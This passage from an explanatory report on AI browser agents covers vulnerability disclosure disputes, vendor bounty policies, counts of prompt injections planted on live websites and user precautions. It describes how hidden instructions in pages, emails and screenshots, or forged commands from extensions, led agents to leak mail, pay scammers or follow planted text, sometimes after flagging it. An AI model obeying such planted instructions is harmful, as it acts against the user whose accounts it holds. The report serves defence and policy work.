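| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that the flaw is patched |
| 20 August | Brave publishes |
| After publication | Brave finds that the fix is still incomplete and reports the problem again |

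Brave later noted that Perplexity had not fully mitigated "the kind of attack described here". Perplexity could therefore have blocked the demonstrated attack but not a variation of it, which would explain why Brave's two tests gave different results. Brave published when it believed the flaw was fixed, as researchers normally should, but readers learned about a method that still worked in some form.

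Brave competes with Perplexity and had a reason to make Comet look unsafe, and its post also promotes its own plans for a safer agent. But Perplexity confirmed the flaw within two days, and Perplexity's own hired auditors had also extracted data from Gmail through prompt injection. Brave's commercial interest is little reason to doubt that the flaw existed, but more reason to be careful with claims about which browser is safest, since Brave didn't put its own unfinished agent through a similar public test.

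The argument about Comet continued in October 2025, when Brave found, according to PPC Land, that Comet could also pick up hidden instructions from screenshots. Perplexity reportedly marked reports of another attack, CometJacking, as "not applicable" because it saw no security impact. Brave's work may also have helped other vendors' users. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on Sahib's own website, credits that work with several security measures that OpenAI adopted in Atlas, though Sahib is not a neutral judge of this.

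### No advisory, and sometimes no repair date

An advisory is a public notice that tells users which versions have a flaw and what to do about it. A company can reasonably argue that users don't need one because an extension updates itself, and that announcing an unfixed flaw mostly helps attackers. This argument works well when the company fixes the flaw within days.

Keeping a flaw private until it is fixed works less well when users could protect themselves in the meantime. In July The Hacker News advised users of Claude in Chrome to turn off "Act without asking" and to review which other extensions could read or change data on claude.ai. Turning off the setting didn't fix the flaw, but it restored the approval step. Anthropic could have given the same advice in May, when it received Manifold's report.

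Under its bounty policy, Anthropic may choose to pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. A help page is a useful place for a permanent warning, but people who installed the extension months ago have little reason to read it again.

A design flaw, such as the one SecurityWeek describes in Atlas, may never be fully fixed. A 90-day deadline makes little sense if nobody expects a complete fix at all.

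OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said publicly that the company was investing in "rapid response loops to stay ahead of our adversaries", as Fortune (2025) reported. Continual improvement is probably the right approach to planted text, but a promise to keep improving has no deadline. A company can make itself more accountable by setting dates for specific changes, such as adding an approval step or removing a permission. Anthropic set a date for retiring Dispatch, so outsiders could see that the company missed its deadline.

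### Should researchers publish a flaw that is still open?

The main argument against publishing a flaw is that attackers will read about it too. They may only need to rewrite a paragraph to adapt the planted text. If the company has no fix ready, publication can put people who never hear the warning at risk.

The case for publishing is that attackers may find the flaw on their own, and users can't avoid a risk they don't know about. Publication also puts pressure on a company that has closed the report. When Weizman published the Dispatch flaw, almost six months after reporting it, waiting had become hard to justify, and users could protect themselves by turning Dispatch off.

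The case for publishing depends a good deal on whether users can protect themselves. With a browser agent they usually can, even if only by keeping it out of their mailbox. To do so, they need to know the product, the affected versions, what the attacker must already control, what could happen and which setting to change, but not the text of the attack or working code.

Other security teams need more detail because a vague warning is hard to believe and even harder to test. A researcher could share the method with an independent specialist, who would publicly confirm the flaw without explaining how to exploit it.

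After vendors declined coordinated disclosure, Trail of Bits described its attacks in detail without naming the products. This served users poorly, because they could learn how the attacks worked but not whether their own browser was affected. Trail of Bits doesn't explain why the vendors declined. The vendors may have thought agreeing on a disclosure date would mean accepting that they had a vulnerability to fix.

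Anthropic requires written confirmation, which makes it difficult to publish even a short warning. A better rule would let researchers publish a warning after a fixed period, without describing the attack method, even if the company needs longer to fix the flaw.

### What the researchers stand to gain

Companies that sell security for browsers, agents or business networks reported most of the attacks on finished products described here. Weizman's article on Dispatch includes a section for "security leaders", recommends governing extensions and AI agents, and has a button to book a demonstration of Forever Security's product. CTech noted that another company, Sweet Security, announced tools against unauthorised agent actions at the same conference where Zenity presented PleaseFix.

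Forever Security received a $600 bounty for taking over Claude in Chrome. A memorable name for the flaw and coverage in the security press are likely worth much more to a security company looking for customers. Researchers therefore have a reason to publish even after a vendor has paid them, and to present a narrow flaw as a problem for the whole industry.

The outside experts journalists consult may have similar interests. CyberScoop quoted Manifold's head of research on ClaudeBleed. Manifold is another company in the same market, and later that month it reported flaws it had found in the extension.

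These interests seem to affect how a flaw is described more than whether it is real. LayerX's emphasis on an extension without permissions and Weizman's untested claims about other Claude features both made a flaw sound broader than the evidence showed. But the vendors confirmed ShadowPrompt and the flaw in the Gemini panel. A company that invented an attack would also risk its reputation when the vendor tried to reproduce it.

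Readers can therefore put the most trust in claims that someone else has confirmed, and less in the severity scores researchers give their own findings. Academic teams are a useful check because they usually have no product to sell, though they more often test on mock websites.

### What AI companies ask of other software makers

AI companies also find flaws in software they didn't write, and the vendors may be slow or unwilling to fix them. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* currently sets a 90-day deadline before Anthropic publishes, with a shorter one for vulnerabilities it reports from 1 January 2027.

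| | Flaws Anthropic finds in others' software, from January 2027 | Flaws outsiders find in Anthropic's products, bounty policy of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 days for the rest, or sooner if a patch comes out | No fixed period; the researcher waits for written confirmation |
| More time for a repair | Usually 14 days on request | No stated limit |
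| No reply | After 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator | Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days |
| Disagreement over severity | Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view | Anthropic decides whether a vulnerability exists |

Anthropic also normally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, which gives users time to update. If attackers are already using a flaw, it aims to publish after seven days.

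This policy doesn't cover reports about Anthropic's own products, and the shorter deadlines weren't in force in 2026. The deadlines still show how long Anthropic thinks other developers should normally need. Anthropic fixed the ShadowPrompt flaw in its extension after 20 days, well within that limit. The code behind Manifold's simulated click was unchanged after 47 days, long enough to miss both new deadlines. Dispatch was still exploitable 174 days after Forever Security's report, nearly twice the current limit.

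Zenity's email attack is harder to repair than an ordinary bug, and Anthropic could say the same of prompt injection in general. But the simulated click and Dispatch flaws were failures to check who had sent a command. The policy allows deadlines to be adjusted for exceptional complexity, but it has no other exception for maintainers whose repairs require a redesign. Other developers are often slow too. Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported, about one in eight, though many of those reports may have been recent. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, so a large company should find it easier to meet the same deadlines.

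Anthropic also treats disputed findings more generously in the ledger than in its bounty programme. When it calculates how often its models find real bugs, it counts duplicates as real, along with flaws that a maintainer won't fix because they fall outside the project's threat model. The difference is fair because the ledger is for tracking whether bugs are real, while a bounty programme is for deciding whom to pay. Anthropic could make the same distinction for its own products by publicly recording that a flaw is real even when it owes the reporter nothing.

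OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadlines. OpenAI usually seeks the vendor's consent before publishing, but reserves the right to publish without it if the vendor is unlikely to act, has not acted diligently enough or disagrees with OpenAI about severity or patching. OpenAI also generally avoids bug bounty programmes. A researcher who reported a flaw in Atlas could reasonably want the same freedom. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company adopted the policy because AI systems are getting better at finding flaws, which will also bring OpenAI more reports about its own products.

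Both companies therefore accept that someone may have to publish a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. Anthropic has also faced criticism for restricting what others may share. In Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 large organisations early access to a model that finds vulnerabilities. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its disclosure terms under pressure from lawmakers and others, including Representative Josh Gottheimer, who had written that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. The same principle would support letting researchers give users a basic warning about an agent.

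### Who could check from outside?

A CVE authority can give a flaw a public number, and CISA sometimes scores the flaw when the US standards institute hasn't, as The Hacker News notes it did for the one in Gemini in Chrome. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, now appoints CVE authorities too, which may give researchers more ways to get a number. With more than one body at the top of the system, somebody has to make sure that the same flaw doesn't get two numbers.

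In June, *Policy Pulse* described a proposed US law that would place the CVE programme permanently under CISA, with a 15-member board. The law could make the programme's funding more stable, but it wouldn't let CISA force a company to fix its agent. The CVE system also has no good way to record that a model follows planted instructions less often than it did a month earlier.

A researcher who can't resolve a report with a vendor can turn to an independent coordinator. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which works with the US government, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. A coordinator could help most when a researcher disputes a vendor's claim that a report duplicates an earlier one, because it could read both reports in confidence if the vendor agreed to share the earlier one.

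*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would file standard flaw reports, and AI companies would run disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. A shared coordination centre would send each report to every company it might affect, which could have spared Cato from reporting HashJack to three companies separately.

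The proposal is voluntary. A common form could show where companies disagree about what counts as a flaw, though it wouldn't settle the disagreement. If Microsoft accepted a report and Google called the same behaviour intended, a shared record would show both decisions and the reasons for them.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act creates legal duties for companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. It covers browsers and appears to cover commercial extensions. It can also cover software on a product's servers if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product can't perform one of its functions without it, as seems true of a browser agent's model.

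Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and ENISA. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, and they must also inform affected users. But a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on a test account would therefore not have been enough on its own to require a report for any of these flaws.

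From 11 December 2027, when the Act's main requirements start, manufacturers will need a coordinated disclosure policy and will have to publish details of the vulnerabilities they fix, including the affected products, the severity and what users should do. For a flaw like ClaudeBleed, users should then get the advisory they didn't get in 2026. It is less clear what a company would have to publish if it retrains a model and the attack still works, but less often.

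## Have real attackers used these flaws, and should people use such agents now?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public, confirmed case of an attacker harming someone by hijacking their browser agent. Researchers have hijacked browser agents many times in demonstrations, and people have planted instructions for AI models on thousands of live web pages. Headlines and incident databases often don't distinguish between demonstrations, planted instructions and attacks that harmed users.

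### Instructions planted on live websites

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made the most detailed count, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then grouped the matches and reviewed them by hand, because many pages with such phrases are tutorials or news articles about the problem. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers, raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

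Few of them tried to steal anything. Some injections had more than one aim, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Expose AI bots, for example in job applications | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
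| Steal data | 13 |

Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine asked only for the AI system's confidential instructions.

Website operators planted about 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Comments and other posts by visitors accounted for 220, or 1.8%. These visitor-posted injections are the closest match to Zenity's attack on Atlas, which began with a stranger's comment in a thread.

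Many of the injections are also too old to have been meant for today's browser agents. Khodayari and colleagues found year-old copies of most of the pages, dating from late 2024, well before Anthropic's pilot. About two thirds of those copies already contained an injection. The injections seem to have been aimed mainly at programs that collect web text in bulk. The count is therefore weak evidence of how interested attackers are in browser agents now.

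Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page given in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden. For closed-source models such as GPT, it was 0.6% across all formats. Some injections failed because the pages were too long for the smaller models to read, rather than because the models resisted them. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

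In the test, most of this text had little effect on a model writing a summary. The test didn't include complete browser agents, with their tools and safeguards, so it doesn't show whether any of the text could make Comet or Claude in Chrome act in a user's account.

Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after its own search of Common Crawl. It found mostly pranks and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI systems away, including one site that lured them to a page that never finished loading. The few attempts at data theft didn't use the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying numbers, so it's hard to tell how much the increase matters.

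Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which also covers findings from the security company Forcepoint, describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. The rate of eight pages per million is low, but it is a lower bound because the search could miss unfamiliar wording, other languages, text inside images, and instructions that hostile sites show only to AI agents. Most importantly, a crawl of public pages doesn't cover emails or calendar invitations, which Zenity used in its attacks on Claude in Chrome and Comet.

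### Attempts to steal money

Security companies have found a smaller number of injections with plainly criminal aims. In March 2026, Unit 42 described twelve live cases, including pages that tried to make an AI agent buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to the attacker. It also reported an injection that it believes is the first aimed at an automated advertising reviewer. The page advertised "military glasses" with fake customer comments and contained 24 attempts to get the advertisement approved.

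Unit 42 concluded that attackers were actively using the technique as a weapon. That fairly describes what they were attempting, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working advertising reviewer. Its severity ratings also reflect the attacker's intent rather than the outcome. For example, it gave a critical rating to a hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections, but Google considered the simple destructive commands in its own findings unlikely to work.

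Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company found in mid-2026. In one, fake software documentation included instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence. The other promoted a fake version of a cryptocurrency service. Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit and ran it with 26 models. With four of the models, the agent paid for the fake licence, though the test used no real money.

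The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the scam's price, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. The site also tried to sell the licence to human programmers, so a payment to the wallet wouldn't show that an AI agent had made it.

One of the websites Zscaler linked to the licence scam, a running blog, is also the source of Unit 42's shoe case. Adding up the cases in different companies' reports may therefore count the same attacker twice.

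### How a demonstration became an "incident"

The OECD runs a monitor that sorts AI news into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it might. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* lists Zenity's PleaseFix presentation as an incident. Zenity staged the WhatsApp attack to show that it worked, and the entry's explanation calls it a proof of concept, but still concludes that "the harm is realized, not just potential" because the agent sent spam to the victim's contacts.

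The OECD has a separate incident entry, *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026), for Zenity's earlier work on Comet. A third OECD entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that Zscaler's two campaigns resulted in "financial losses", but Zscaler reported none. The error may have come from Zscaler's statement that its tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact", which is a misleading way to describe payments in a sandbox.

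None of the three entries classed as incidents of realised harm identifies a person whom an attacker harmed through an AI agent, and two of them come from the same research team. The monitor labels its summaries and explanations as AI-generated and warns readers not to report them as the OECD's official views. They are useful for finding news stories, but counting victims requires reading the original research.

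### What the lack of confirmed victims can show

A hijacked browser agent leaves few signs that a victim or a website would notice. It works through the victim's own logins, so there is "no anomalous login to alert on", as Borah notes. A victim who later found that a stranger had read their mail would probably suspect a stolen password.

We can infer more from the absence of confirmed cases if hijackings are more likely to become public. If one in a hundred became public, there would be about a 5% chance that none had after 300 hijackings (0.99³⁰⁰). If one in five did, the chance would be about that low after 14 hijackings. Nobody knows the real share, and it surely differs between attacks.

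The lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence that no large, conspicuous campaign has succeeded, because an attack that emptied bank accounts or sent spam to thousands of people's contacts would be hard to miss. It is weak evidence that nobody has quietly copied a few mailboxes. Searches of the web don't rule that out either, particularly for attacks through the command channel, because a forged command need not leave any text on a public page.

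The companies that run the agents are better able than outsiders to detect attacks, since they process the agent's instructions and can compare them with the user's request. If they published how many attempts they had detected and how many had succeeded, outsiders would have much better evidence.

Attackers may also have decided that these attacks weren't yet worth the effort. Google argues that hijacked AI systems used to be too unreliable to be of much use to them. More capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers can now use AI to automate their own work. Google therefore expects these attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, so a low number of attacks in 2026 is weak evidence that 2027 will be similar.

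### Should people use browser agents now?

The programmer Simon Willison was an early critic. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), he wrote that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". He called the pilot's 11.2% attack success rate catastrophic and doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risks, though he praised Anthropic for being open about them.

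Those remarks date from August 2025, a year before the general release, and published attack success rates have fallen far since. His point about users holds up better, because Anthropic still tells people to choose trustworthy sites, watch for suspicious behaviour and review proposed actions, and it holds them responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. Automatic approval makes some of these decisions for users, but they still have to decide which accounts to expose.

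Anthropic holds that its layers of protection make general release reasonable, although some risk remains. Gavish (2026), writing about Google's own products in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly says that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Some academics oppose releasing such products at all. The scientists in Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* point to serious security problems.

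In December 2025, the research firm Gartner told companies to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, the block was meant to last until companies could manage the risks adequately. Besides prompt injection, Gartner was worried about agents ordering the wrong goods and employees getting agents to complete their security training.

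Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) called a blanket ban futile because the technology was already everywhere in the workplace. The definition of an AI browser also makes a ban hard to apply. Thurrott's *Gartner* reports that the definition requires two features, one of which is a sidebar that can summarise the open page. Microsoft's Edge has such a sidebar, so a company that uses Edge would have to disable features instead of blocking the browser. A ban on AI browsers could also miss Claude in Chrome, which is an extension to an ordinary browser.

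*Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'*, a PC Mag article republished by APH Networks, says that a UK government agency had also flagged these browsers as a potential threat. In July 2026, *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, warned that BioShocking affected both businesses and ordinary users. The UK's NCSC doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. If the agency is right, limiting what the agent can reach makes more sense than waiting for a fix.

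Whether to use a browser agent therefore depends mostly on the task. It seems reasonable now to let an agent compare products on public pages in a browser with no important logins. Giving it access to a main email account is much harder to justify, because the account contains text from strangers and can be used to reset other passwords.

Anthropic's own advice is close to this. The company strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information, work accounts with sensitive company data, or sites that contain other people's personal information. Read literally, this advice rules out most people's email, although the extension has built-in tasks for Gmail. It also rules out many of the internal company systems that Anthropic gives as examples of where the product is useful.

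### Which precautions help against which attacks?

| Precaution | Against hostile content | Against forged commands |
|---|---|---|
| Separate browser profile with few logins | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Few other extensions | No effect | Prevents attacks that need a hostile extension |
| Manual approval | Helps if the user reads each request | Helps if the attacker can't press the button |
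| Short list of permitted sites | Limits the damage to those sites | Should limit the damage to those sites |
| Current versions | Prevents known attacks on the browser itself | Prevents attacks that the vendor has fixed |

**A separate profile** is probably the most useful precaution, because it works even when every other defence has failed. Chrome keeps each profile's cookies and extensions apart, so an agent in one profile can't use the logins in another. The main mailbox should stay out of the agent's profile for the reason given above. A separate profile doesn't protect local files from an agent that can read them, as Comet could. It also wouldn't have stopped the attack on Dispatch if the user's everyday profile was signed in to claude.ai and had the hostile extension installed.

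**Removing other extensions** would have prevented ClaudeBleed, BragJack and the simulated click, which all started from another extension. An easy way to do this is to use a new browser profile with only the agent's extension installed. Removing extensions doesn't protect against a hostile email, and it wouldn't have stopped ShadowPrompt, which any website could use.

**Manual approval** lets the user catch an action that doesn't fit the task. Users of Claude in Chrome now have to turn it on themselves. Watching the agent is useful even after approving its plan, because Borah reports a test in which the agent visited a site the plan hadn't mentioned. An approval has little value if software can give it, as The Hacker News reported of Dispatch in November.

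**Limiting the sites** an agent can access reduces the number of accounts an attacker can combine. Anthropic's advice to start with trusted sites is less helpful than it sounds, because a trustworthy site can display a stranger's text. Gmail, for example, was not at fault in Zenity's attack. It is more useful to check who can add text to the page.

**Updating** can fix flaws in the browser as well as in the agent. Trail of Bits found that many AI browsers run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker could use planted text to send the agent to a page that exploits one of the unpatched flaws and takes over the whole browser. Users can't install a patch that the browser's maker hasn't released, so it makes sense to choose a browser whose maker passes on Chromium's fixes quickly.

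Organisations can do more than individuals. Borah recommends finding out which employees use agents and which accounts those agents can reach, then keeping email, cloud systems and source code out of the agents' profiles. Organisations should also record every instruction the agents receive and every action they take.

Borah's most useful suggestion may be step-up authentication, in which a website requires fresh proof of identity, such as a touch on a physical security key, before a risky action. The agent can't touch the key, whether the attacker used a hostile email or a forged command. But the employee could still approve the attacker's action by mistake, so the website needs to show exactly what the touch will approve.
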